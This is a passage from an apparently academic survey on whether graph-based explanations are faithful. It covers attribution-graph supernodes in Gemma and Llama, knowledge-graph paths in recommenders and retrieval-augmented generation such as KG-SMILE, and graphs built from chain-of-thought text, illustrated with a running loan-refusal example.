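Patel and colleagues looked for such mechanisms by annotating graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the ten rated highest and found two worth reporting. One passage ended "the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph had supernodes for rivers, although the passage didn't mention water, and a longer continuation read "Fork of the Flathead River". Gemma may have been planning ahead, but the only evidence so far is the supernode labels and the longer continuation.

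### Why a high score doesn't make a graph faithful

The pipeline failed on arithmetic when Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Earlier work had found that other models use separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Of the 1,885 supernodes the pipeline produced, 65% were labelled as surface features of the text, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% as promoting some number. Only 12 were labelled as anything like a step in an addition. The labels for 60 + 90 included "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'".

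Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful about the computation. Neither test changes a feature and checks the model's answer, so a supernode for digits could pass both even if removing it had no effect on the sum.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a finding that automatic interpretability scores for sparse autoencoder features can be similar for a trained language model and one with random weights. The random model has learned nothing, so a high score can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

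### Grouping features by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by their role in the computation. The researchers mainly studied the neurons of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Excerpts show the words around the point where a neuron is active, but the researchers found that the eight preceding tokens explain its activity well only in the first three layers.

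ADAG gives each feature an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for every prompt. One list estimates how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation. The other estimates how much the feature raised or lowered each of the most likely next tokens. For two features $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $b_c$ that of their output lists. Their overall similarity is

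$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c^+\, b_c^+}{a_c^+ + b_c^+}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both features appear, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only when both values are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

If two features respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their similarity is zero, which keeps them in separate supernodes. Grouping them would hide their opposing effects. If one feature adds 2.0 to "Austin" and the other subtracts 1.5, a single edge from their supernode would show only 0.5.

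Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then divides the features into groups, but the researchers choose how many. They used 64 for questions about state capitals. Almost no pairs of features within these groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs with a simpler clustering method. The boundaries between groups are still blurry, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where scores near 0 mean that groups overlap.

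Language models also write the labels. For eight hand-made supernodes in the Dallas graph, the models' descriptions predicted the input lists about as well as a human expert's, with average correlations of 0.774 for the models and 0.779 for the expert. They predicted the output lists better than the expert's did, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, the software had an advantage because it kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same score.

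The labels also vary more than the groups do. Two tables in the paper name the same clusters differently. Cluster 14 is "Huntington state names" in one and "West North" in the other. Cluster 8, which suppresses certain answers, is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. These names could give a reader quite different ideas of what the same neurons do.

The interventions give some of the labels better support. Llama normally answers "Austin" to the Dallas question with a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model answered "Texas". Most of the other clusters, including "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids", had little effect on their own.

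Arora and colleagues used ADAG to trace 10,000 addition problems and found clusters that were active for even sums or for sums near a particular number, the kind of structure that Patel and colleagues' pipeline missed. For 18 + 24, removing a cluster for even sums raised the probabilities of the wrong answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits the cluster's label. But the model's top answer was still 42 whichever cluster they removed or doubled. The computation may be spread over so many clusters that changing one at a time isn't enough to change the answer.

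### Testing features on other prompts

Birardi and Paulo work out a feature's role from its responses to a few related sentences, which they call probe prompts. These are unrelated to the probes that read concepts from activations. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five probe prompts, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature was active on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. In the probe prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", and it responded most strongly just before the word "capital", so the researchers named it "Say (capital)".

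Fixed rules sort the features into four roles. For example, a feature counts as a detector for one word if it responds most strongly to that word in at least 80% of the sentences and has no other peak. The researchers tuned these thresholds on a few early graphs, so the thresholds partly reflect judgement. But anyone can check which rule put a feature in its group, whereas choices made by GPT-5 mini are much harder to check.

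The groups were tested in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another, to make the model give the second state's capital instead of the first's. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random sets with the same number of features in each model layer. When the task was to give a painter's first name, the labelled groups worked for only 18.9% of pairs. All these figures count the best result from several attempts, including different combinations of groups and different intervention strengths.

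For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with a human annotator's. Their rules put 458 features into eight supernodes, while the annotator put about 22 into five. With Dallas as the target, swapping the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and swapping the human groups did so for 38. When the researchers shuffled the human labels among the same features, none of the swaps worked.

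The two sets of groups didn't succeed on exactly the same states. Only the human groups worked for the prompts about Kansas City (Missouri) and Fargo (North Dakota), and only the automatic ones worked for Colorado Springs. A successful swap shows that a set of nodes is good enough to steer the model, but two very different sets can pass the test.

### Is there one correct set of nodes?

If networks had natural units, like the atoms in a molecule, researchers could use those units as nodes. Sparse autoencoders looked like a promising way to find them. A canonical set of units would be complete, and none of its members would break down into smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find such a set by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The larger autoencoders had features that captured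 information the smaller ones missed, so the smaller sets weren't complete. But many features in the larger sets broke down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Retraining the autoencoder can also change the features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites recent findings of this instability as a reason to doubt how reliable the features are in practice. A node could appear in or vanish from the graph of Maria's refusal even though the bank's model had not changed.

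Switching to neurons avoids this problem, because neurons are part of the model, but it changes the graph. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on Gemma's neurons, it could place only 22% of them in supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode and the neuron graph didn't. Someone with only the neuron graph might wrongly conclude that Gemma hadn't used the state to reach its answer.

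Even a stable feature with a clear label may not activate on everything the label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

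That is only 6% of the features with good scores, but the researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or that didn't respond reliably to shortened excerpts. They also checked whether the new texts were the problem, but human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples.

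One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may not respond to algebra if algebra has its own feature. Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. In Maria's graph, a "late payment" feature might respond to "paid late" but not to "missed the due date", and the node would then be missing because of a gap in the feature.

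### Two graphs for the same decision

Even a perfect list of features might not determine the graph. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that were trained on simple logic functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one explanation.

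Suppose a bank refuses a loan if it is large and the applicant paid late in March or June. With $L$ for a large loan, $M$ for late in March and $J$ for late in June, there are two ways to compute this:

$$L \land (M \lor J) \;=\; (L \land M) \lor (L \land J)$$

Here $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The graph for the left side has a node for "late at least once", which it combines with the size of the loan. The graph for the right side instead has one node for "large loan and late in March" and another for "large loan and late in June", and either is enough for a refusal.

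| Large loan | Late in March | Late in June | Late at least once | Large and late in March | Large and late in June | Decision in both graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no | approve |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | approve |

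The other three combinations also involve small loans, and both graphs approve them, so changing the application cannot show which graph is right. The difference could still matter, because a network with a general "late at least once" node might reuse it in other decisions.

Looking inside the network may help, but not always. Suppose the network contains both routes, and either one is enough to make it refuse the loan. Two researchers could then find circuits that each reproduce all the decisions but share no nodes except the inputs and the output. Both circuits would be real parts of the network, but neither would be the only explanation.

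### What survives if several graphs are useful

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A loan officer may want five nodes and an engineer five hundred. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be enough for practical purposes if it predicts the system's behaviour and helps people control it. Birardi and Paulo's data also fit this view. When they looked for natural groups among about 8,000 features, three methods gave 8, 10 and 13 groups. They treat their four roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

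This works well when one graph is a simplified version of another, but the two loan graphs aren't related that way. Merging the second graph's two intermediate nodes gives "large loan and late at least once", which is the first graph's decision, not its node for "late at least once". The two graphs are conflicting accounts of how the network reaches the decision, and choosing a level of detail doesn't settle which is right.

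Claims are safer when all the acceptable graphs agree on them. Both loan graphs predict that the bank would have approved a small loan despite the late payments. Claims about a specific intervention also remain valid, as long as they identify the features involved. The human-chosen features in the Dallas graph can change Gemma's answer to "Austin" for most other states, regardless of how the features are named.

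Claims about how many concepts or steps a model used are much weaker, because they depend on the choice of features and groups. Claims that something played no part are also much weaker. Even if Maria's graph has no node for religion, the network may still have used that concept through features that the annotator left out or named after something else.

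## Explaining answers by paths through a store of facts

The nodes in an external knowledge graph have names from the start, because people or software built the graph as a store of facts about things like Maria, hard rock or diabetes. This makes them easier to identify than features in a neural network, which someone has to name afterwards. However, it is uncertain whether a path through those facts had anything to do with the system's answer.

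Whether a path on the screen shows how a system reached its answer depends on how the system uses the graph, and three different uses can produce the same picture. Some systems find an answer by following a path. Others retrieve facts and pass them as text to a language model, which writes the answer. Software can also look up facts after the answer exists, to make the answer easier to understand.

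| When the system uses the graph | What a displayed path proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To compute the answer | The path was enough to produce the answer under the system's rules | Whether the facts are true, and why other candidates lost |
| Before a language model answers | The facts were in the prompt | Whether the model used them |
| After the answer exists | The graph connects the answer to these facts | How the system reached the answer |

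### A recommendation that follows a path

In Celino's web radio example, the system computes its recommendation from this path:

John —loves→ hard rock —is a kind of→ rock ←broadcasts— station X

The system follows the last edge backwards, from the genre to a station that broadcasts it. A recommender could apply the same rule to any user $u$, genres $g$ and $h$, and station $s$:

$$\text{loves}(u,g)\;\land\;\text{kind of}(g,h)\;\land\;\text{broadcasts}(s,h)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{recommend}(u,s)$$

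If someone deleted "hard rock is a kind of rock", the path would break and station X would drop off John's list. This follows from the rule, so no experiment is needed to establish it. If John also loves blues and the rule finds a similar path from blues to station X, deleting just one path leaves the recommendation in place. An app that displays only one of them makes the recommendation appear to depend on that path alone.

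The path doesn't explain the ranking, though. Suppose station Z also broadcasts rock, and the app puts X first because more people listen to it. John's paths to the two stations differ only in the last node, and neither includes the listener numbers that decided the order. Celino notes that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which here means why the app put X ahead of Z.

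Many recommenders don't use rules. RippleNet and KGCN turn the user and each item into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and score the pair by multiplying the lists term by term and adding the results. The graph only helps to shape those numbers. While shaping them, the system gives some relations and items more weight, called attention, and developers have presented the most heavily weighted ones as an explanation. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders that combine text, images and other media, lists the lack of a unified standard for checking the faithfulness of these systems' explanations as an unsolved problem.

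### Scrambling the facts

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether systems like these depend on what the facts mean. They trained each model with its original graph, froze the model, and then altered every edge. In some versions they swapped relation names between edges, connected edges to the wrong nodes, or deleted all but 10 edges. In another, a program trained by reinforcement learning to keep the model's performance high replaced the relations with implausible ones.

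Besides recommenders, they tested MHGRN, a model that answers multiple-choice questions by combining the text with related facts from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge. RippleNet's scores on the film dataset MovieLens-20M are AUC values, the probability, as a percentage, that a model ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one. Random ranking would score 50.

| Graph at test time | MHGRN, OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | RippleNet, MovieLens-20M AUC (%) |
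| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.00 | 57.21 | 97.46 |
| Relation names swapped | 67.30 | 53.42 | 97.46 |
| Edges connected to wrong nodes | 67.00 | 52.22 | 93.42 |
| All but 10 edges deleted | 67.60 | 51.00 | 90.22 |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 67.70 | 55.52 | 97.25 |
| Separate model without a graph | 62.00 | 53.41 | 91.30 |

Swapping the relation names made no visible difference to RippleNet, but changing the connections did. An explanation for one of its recommendations might include relation names such as "loves" or "is a kind of", even though those names had almost no influence on the score.

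The OpenBookQA result is odder, because MHGRN lost less than half a percentage point when nearly the whole graph was removed. When the researchers replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, the model still scored 66.40%, compared with 62.00% for a model without a graph, so roughly three-quarters of the graph's apparent benefit didn't depend on having its facts at test time. Training with a graph may have changed how the model handles the text.

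On CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, the simple alterations removed the benefit of the graph. The graph altered by the trained program kept a little over half of that benefit. But the program was rewarded for preserving performance, so its success shows that a model can work with some nonsensical graphs, not that wrong facts are generally harmless.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN had weighted most heavily on questions it answered correctly. For a question about James, who wanted something more personal than printed cards, the original path linked "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym, while the scrambled path linked them by "does not desire". On a scale from 0 to 1, the relevance of the original paths averaged only 0.08 for CommonsenseQA and 0.11 for OpenBookQA, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for the scrambled ones. The raters agreed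 with one another only slightly, so these small differences mean little, but most of the paths weren't plausible explanations.

### Where a retrieved path stops determining the answer

The models in that study had a component built to process graphs. Newer systems often write the facts into a language model's prompt instead, a method called graph-based retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a loan officer asks the bank's assistant why the bank might refuse Maria:

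1. Software finds the entities in the question and matches them to nodes. Here it finds Maria.
2. It expands outwards along the edges. The March and June instalments are one step from Maria, and high credit risk is two steps away. Her address and savings account may come along as well.
3. A ranking program selects some of these triples and adds them to the prompt as text, next to the question.
4. The language model writes an answer.

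Between steps 3 and 4, the path stops determining the output. An auditor can read the prompt and check each triple against the bank's graph, but the language model works from the whole prompt and from what it learned in training, and nothing forces it to follow the path.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, give a formula for the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with a graph $G$:

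$$P(a\mid q,G)=\sum_{H\subseteq G}P_{\text{ret}}(H\mid q,G)\;P_{\text{LM}}(a\mid q,H)$$

Here $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the retriever's probability of choosing the subgraph $H$, and $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability of giving the answer when it receives $H$. The sum covers every subgraph that the retriever might choose, but in practice the system uses only the best one it finds, $H^*$. The formula does not require the answer to depend on the facts. If the facts do not affect the model's output, $P_{\text{LM}}(a\mid q,H^*)$ equals $P_{\text{LM}}(a\mid q)$, and the user still sees the same subgraph. Suppose the model would give late payments as the reason with a probability of 0.85 without the facts and 0.90 with them. The subgraph fully supports the answer but raises its probability by only 0.05.

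Retrieval can also fail before the model receives its input. *LSP-RAG* (2026) describes how irrelevant triples accumulate over several steps and mislead the model, while useful ones can look irrelevant on their own. The triple "June instalment is evidence of high credit risk" doesn't mention Maria, so a program that scores each triple separately might drop it and break the path in the middle.

The order of the facts also affects how well language models answer. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) compared intact paths with the same triples in random order, and the models consistently did better with the intact paths. A drawing of the subgraph would look the same in both cases. The comparison does not show which fact produced a given answer.

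*OntoKG-EQ* (2026) points out that an answer may not follow from the retrieved facts. Checking that it does is worthwhile, but doesn't show whether the model used those facts. An assistant could blame Maria's late payments because applicants in its training data were often refused for that reason, and its answer would still follow from the triples in the prompt.

### Estimating each fact's influence with KG-SMILE

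Taking a fact away and asking again is a more direct test. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) does this by removing nodes, edges or parts of a path and observing how the output changes. KG-SMILE removes random sets of triples and estimates how much each part of the graph mattered. In trial $i$, the remaining graph is

$$P_i(G)=G\setminus\{T_{i1},T_{i2},\dots,T_{in}\}$$

where the $T$s are the triples that the software removed. The language model answers again, and the software measures the similarity $S_i$ between the new answer and the original. It also gives the trial a weight based on how much the graph changed. Finally, it fits a linear model, called a surrogate because it stands in for the real system:

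$$S_i=\beta_0+\beta_1W_{i1}P_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kW_{ik}P_{ik}+\varepsilon_i$$

The $P$s record what changed in the trial, the $W$s are the weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Fitting means choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the average squared error. The software then colours the graph by coefficient, with the strongest colours on the parts that influenced the answer most.

A small example without the weights shows what the surrogate can and can't capture. $M$ is 1 when the software has removed Maria's March instalment and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is defined the same way for her June instalment.

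| Removed | Similarity if March matters most | Similarity if either fact is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| March | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| June | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If March matters most, $S = 1.0 - 0.6M - 0.1J$ fits all four trials exactly. If either fact is enough, the best fit is $S = 1.2 - 0.4M - 0.4J$. This improves on removing one fact at a time, which would have shown no influence for either. But it predicts a similarity of 0.8 when one instalment is removed, even though the answer didn't change, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either fact is enough.

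The paper's formula for the weights looks wrong as printed:

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$C_i$ is the cosine similarity between the original and altered graphs, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. Methods of this kind normally give more weight to altered graphs that are closer to the original. But with $\sigma = 1$, this formula gives a weight of 0.44 to a graph with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.96 to one with a similarity of 0.2. The formula would make sense if $C_i$ were a distance, so this may be only a misprint.

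### Results on ten diabetes questions

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues tested KG-SMILE with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten questions about a diabetes-related part of the biomedical dataset PrimeKGQA. They chose to use 20 altered graphs per explanation after trying numbers between 10 and 120.

For each question, they marked the nodes that an explanation should highlight and measured how well KG-SMILE ranked them. The average AUC was 0.88 at a model temperature of 0 and 0.74 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls the randomness of the model's word choice. At temperature 0, eight questions scored 0.89 or more, and the other two, both about diabetes in newborns, scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

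This test gives higher scores to explanations that match expectations. If GPT-3.5-turbo had relied on an irrelevant node, a faithful explanation would have highlighted that node and scored lower for it.

The surrogate fitted the trials almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of about 1 in every configuration. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a linear model can fit any data perfectly if it has as many coefficients as there are trials. It can also fit perfectly if only one part of the graph matters and the similarity takes just two values. The paper doesn't report how well the surrogate predicts the effect of removals left out of the fit, which would have been a harder test.

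To test stability, the researchers added one triple to the graph and compared the explanations before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.91 at both temperatures, so their table doesn't support their conclusion that explanations were more stable at temperature 0. At that temperature, nine of the ten explanations didn't change, but one scored only 0.10.

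That score may be another misprint, but the explanation arguably should have changed. One of the ten questions was what insulin-like growth factor receptor binding is associated with, and the new triple associated it with type 1 diabetes. A stable explanation is a good sign only when the new fact doesn't supply a new answer.

The evidence for faithfulness is weakest. The researchers correlated KG-SMILE's AUC scores with GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on outside benchmarks. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.933 at temperature 0 and 0.070 at temperature 1, but its table gives 0.976 and 0.846. Even if the figures agreed, they would show only that the highlighted nodes matched expectations more often when the model was more accurate, not that the model had used those nodes.

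They also incorrectly describe the system as keeping strictly to the graph at temperature 0 and drawing on the model's own knowledge at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable word every time, and that word can come from its training as easily as from a retrieved triple. Temperature 0 does make the experiment cleaner. At temperature 1, two answers can differ even if nobody has removed anything, so the change after a removal has to be compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

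Removing a fact can still be misleading when the model has already learned it. If "France is located in Europe" is deleted from the prompt, a language model will almost certainly still place France in Europe. KG-SMILE would correctly report that removing the triple didn't change the answer, but the model may have used the triple when it was there. Replacing the fact with a false one would be more informative. If the prompt puts France in Asia and the answer does too, the model is using the prompt.

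### Attaching facts to a classifier's output

Some systems add facts only after a model has produced its output. Dragoni and Donadello, in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, describe an "explanation graph" for an app that monitors people's diets. The user photographs a meal, a neural network identifies the dish, and an attribution tool lists the ingredients behind the classification. Experts have to define by hand how the network's outputs relate to properties that people recognise. Dragoni and Donadello write this relation as a comprehension axiom:

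$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} O_i(x)\;\leftrightarrow\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{l} A_i(x)$$

The $O$s are the network's outputs for an image $x$ and the $A$s are the recognisable properties. A simple axiom for one dish might be

$$\text{Carbonara}(x)\leftrightarrow\text{ContainsBacon}(x)\land\text{ContainsEggs}(x)$$

The arrow points both ways, so this axiom would also classify a fried breakfast as a carbonara. Adding pasta to the axiom would fix that, but it would still define the dish rather than describe what the network responded to in the photograph.

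The explanation graph combines facts from three sources. In Dragoni and Donadello's example, a user has eaten five portions of cold cuts in a week, but their guideline allows only two. The app's data provide the food, the user and the broken rule. Public knowledge bases add that cold cuts contain animal fats and salt, and that eating too many can lead to cardiovascular disease. The user's health record adds their age and high blood pressure. Software then fills in a template to produce a message that points out the excess, warns about the disease and suggests fresh fish. The software can leave out facts that the recipient has no right to see, so a patient and a clinician may get different explanations of the same event.

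Most of this graph explains why cold cuts are bad for this person, which is probably what the user wants to know, but it doesn't explain why the network detected cold cuts. If the network had misclassified smoked salmon as ham, the facts about ham would still be true and the message would seem just as plausible. The ingredient list is the only link to the network's computation, and Dragoni and Donadello leave it to future work to test whether such properties match the features the network learned.

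The researchers tested the messages with 120 people over 49 days. Of these, 92 received the full messages, while 28 were only told which rule they had broken. Violations of the rules for single meals fell by 77% among those who received the full messages and 50% among the others. For daily rules the figures were 62% and 42%, and for weekly rules 40% and 7%. The fuller messages may well have helped, but the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the app relied on users to report what they ate. The study measured eating habits, so it provides no evidence about whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier.

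### Missing, outdated and wrong facts

A wrong fact affects each kind of system differently. If John's recommender wrongly lists station X as a rock station, the recommendation is bad, but the path still shows accurately how it was reached, so anyone who checks the path can find the error. A language model might repeat a wrong fact from its prompt or override it with something it learned in training, and the displayed subgraph would look the same either way. In the diet app, a wrong fact about salt would make the explanation wrong without affecting the classification.

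Outdated facts are harder to trace. Suppose Maria proves she paid the June instalment on time, and the bank corrects its graph after the refusal. A path drawn from the corrected graph will omit a fact the system may have used. Reconstructing the decision would require a record of what the system retrieved at the time.

It is often unclear how common such errors are. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that popular systems such as GraphRAG, LightRAG and PathRAG don't check each stage for trustworthiness, so a mistake in extracting facts, building the graph or retrieving from it stays hidden until it causes a wrong answer. Some mistakes won't cause a wrong answer and so will stay hidden, given how well MHGRN did on OpenBookQA with scrambled facts. Raman and colleagues also found that some of the original relations in their graphs were wrong, and that scrambling occasionally corrected them.

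Missing facts pose another problem, because software often fills the gaps with predictions. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, give the example of a graph that lacks a treatment for diabetes. A model scores every candidate and should rank insulin near the top. Once "insulin treats diabetes" is added, it looks like any other edge unless the software marks it as a prediction. Each predicted edge on a path adds another chance of error.

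To explain a prediction like this, researchers look for the facts in the training data that it depended on. Lonardi and colleagues call a set of facts a necessary explanation if it is the smallest set whose removal, followed by retraining, does the most damage to the prediction's rank. They measure the damage as

$$\Psi = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose insulin ranks first. Removing one fact moves it to 16th place, so $\Psi = 15$, and removing a different set of two facts moves it to 31st, so $\Psi = 30$. The second explanation is more effective but longer, so neither is simply better. Retraining the model for every candidate explanation would take too much computing time, so most algorithms estimate the effect instead.

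A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that would support the prediction without the rest of the training data. It needn't be necessary, because other facts might support the same prediction. For both kinds of explanation, the algorithms select facts only by their effect on the prediction, regardless of what the facts mean. The most effective explanation for "insulin treats diabetes" could therefore be a fact that no doctor would consider relevant.

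## Turning written reasoning into a graph

A language model writes its chain of thought while working towards a particular answer, which makes the text a tempting source for a graph of the model's reasons. To build the graph, software has to split the text into steps, decide what each step does, and work out which earlier steps it relies on. The text often allows more than one way to do this.

### Five steps and an abandoned idea

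Suppose the bank's model writes this about Maria's application:

| Step | Text | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maria paid her March and June instalments late. | premise |
| 2 | Two late payments make her a high credit risk. | inference |
| 3 | A guarantor could make the loan safe enough. | inference |
| 4 | But the application doesn't name a guarantor. | check |
| 5 | The bank should refuse the loan. | conclusion |

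One annotator might draw four edges, each from an earlier step to a later one:

- 1 → 2, support: the late payments are the reason for calling her a high risk.
- 2 → 3, dependence: a guarantor only matters if there is a risk to cover.
- 3 → 4, objection: step 4 rules out the idea in step 3.
- 2 → 5, support: the high risk is the reason for the refusal.

In this graph, steps 3 and 4 are a dead end. They deal with the option of a guarantor, which the model dropped before refusing the loan because of the risk. A second annotator might add a support edge from step 4 to step 5, because a high-risk applicant with a guarantor might have got the loan. This choice matters to Maria because only the second graph suggests that finding a guarantor might help.

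Both readings are reasonable, and rereading the text won't settle which is right. An experimenter could delete step 4, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still refuses. The second graph also has a path from step 3 to the refusal through an objection. Software that ignored the edge types would list "a guarantor could make the loan safe enough" among the reasons for refusing her.

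### How well annotators agree

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme with eight types of step and 14 types of edge. A sentence is split in two if its halves do different jobs, such as stating a result and then deciding to double-check it. Four of the researchers annotated 31 chains of thought on maths and science problems, with two people on each chain. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for edges. People outside the project might agree less. The annotators also all started from the same division into steps, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where a step ends.

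Annotators disagreed most often about whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labelled a proposal to find a point's coordinates with the midpoint formula as reasoning, while another labelled it as a plan. That choice also changes the label on the edge to the next step.

Lee and colleagues then had Google's Gemini models annotate 1,260 chains of thought. Measured against the human graphs, the best models had an F1 score of 0.865 for step types (F1 balances missed items against false ones) but only 0.646 for edges. When the researchers instead corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand, the F1 score for edges was 0.869. People who start from a finished graph probably leave in edges they wouldn't have drawn but can't call wrong, like the one from step 4 to step 5.

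*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the text at words like "therefore" and "however" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. Every step in Maria's example is shorter than that, so the guarantor and the objection could end up in the same node. The language model Llama 3.1 8B then labels the relation between each pair of steps.

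*LCoT-GV* (2026) draws an edge between two steps when a classifier finds that one entails or contradicts the other. Testing steps in pairs can miss premises that entail a conclusion only in combination. For example, "Maria paid late twice" and "the bank refuses anyone who paid late twice" together entail a refusal, but neither does alone. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a language model lists each step's direct dependencies and gives each one a confidence from 0 to 1, with lower values for links the text only implies. A confidence value would suit the disputed edge from step 4 to step 5.

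*VeryTrace* (2026) translates each reasoning step into a formal step with explicit premises, so that software can check the arithmetic and logic. This catches arithmetic errors, but a valid argument for refusing Maria isn't evidence that the model refused her for that reason.

### What the shape of the text reveals

Long chains of thought contain many mistakes that the model doesn't seem to build on. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. However, the automatic graphs miss some edges, which can make a mistake look unused when the model did build on it.

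Banfi and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to predict whether the final answer was right from the graph's structure, without the words. On graduate-level science questions, its predictions were correct for 64.8% to 70.5% of the chains of thought, depending on which of three language models had written them. A simpler baseline based on length was correct for 57.6% to 65.9%.

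A similar network that assessed single steps recognised only 7.9% of the steps that a language model judge had marked as hallucinated. This isn't surprising, because a false statement can have the same connections as a true one.

Early steps, which mostly contained planning, mattered most when the network correctly predicted that an answer was right. The network gave more weight to steps that combined many lines of reasoning when it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong. Banfi and colleagues point out that these patterns explain the network's predictions, not the language model.

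### Measuring influence between sentences

All these edges are based on the meaning of the text. An edge can also record how much an earlier sentence affects the probability of a later one. Lee and colleagues compared their edges with an existing measure of this kind, Thought Anchors, which hides one step from the model's attention and records how much the model's predictions for a later step change. This measure predicted their edges little better than linking each step to the ones just before it.

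This mismatch doesn't show which graph is wrong. Hiding step 1 of Maria's example might change very little, because step 2 repeats that she made two late payments.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a whole graph from such measurements. Their method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), has a node for every sentence in the prompt and in the model's output. CAGE can use several measures of influence. The simplest replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence markers and records how far the log-probability of each later sentence falls.

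If $T_{ij}$ is the measured influence of sentence $j$ on a later sentence $i$, CAGE sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming edges add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}$$

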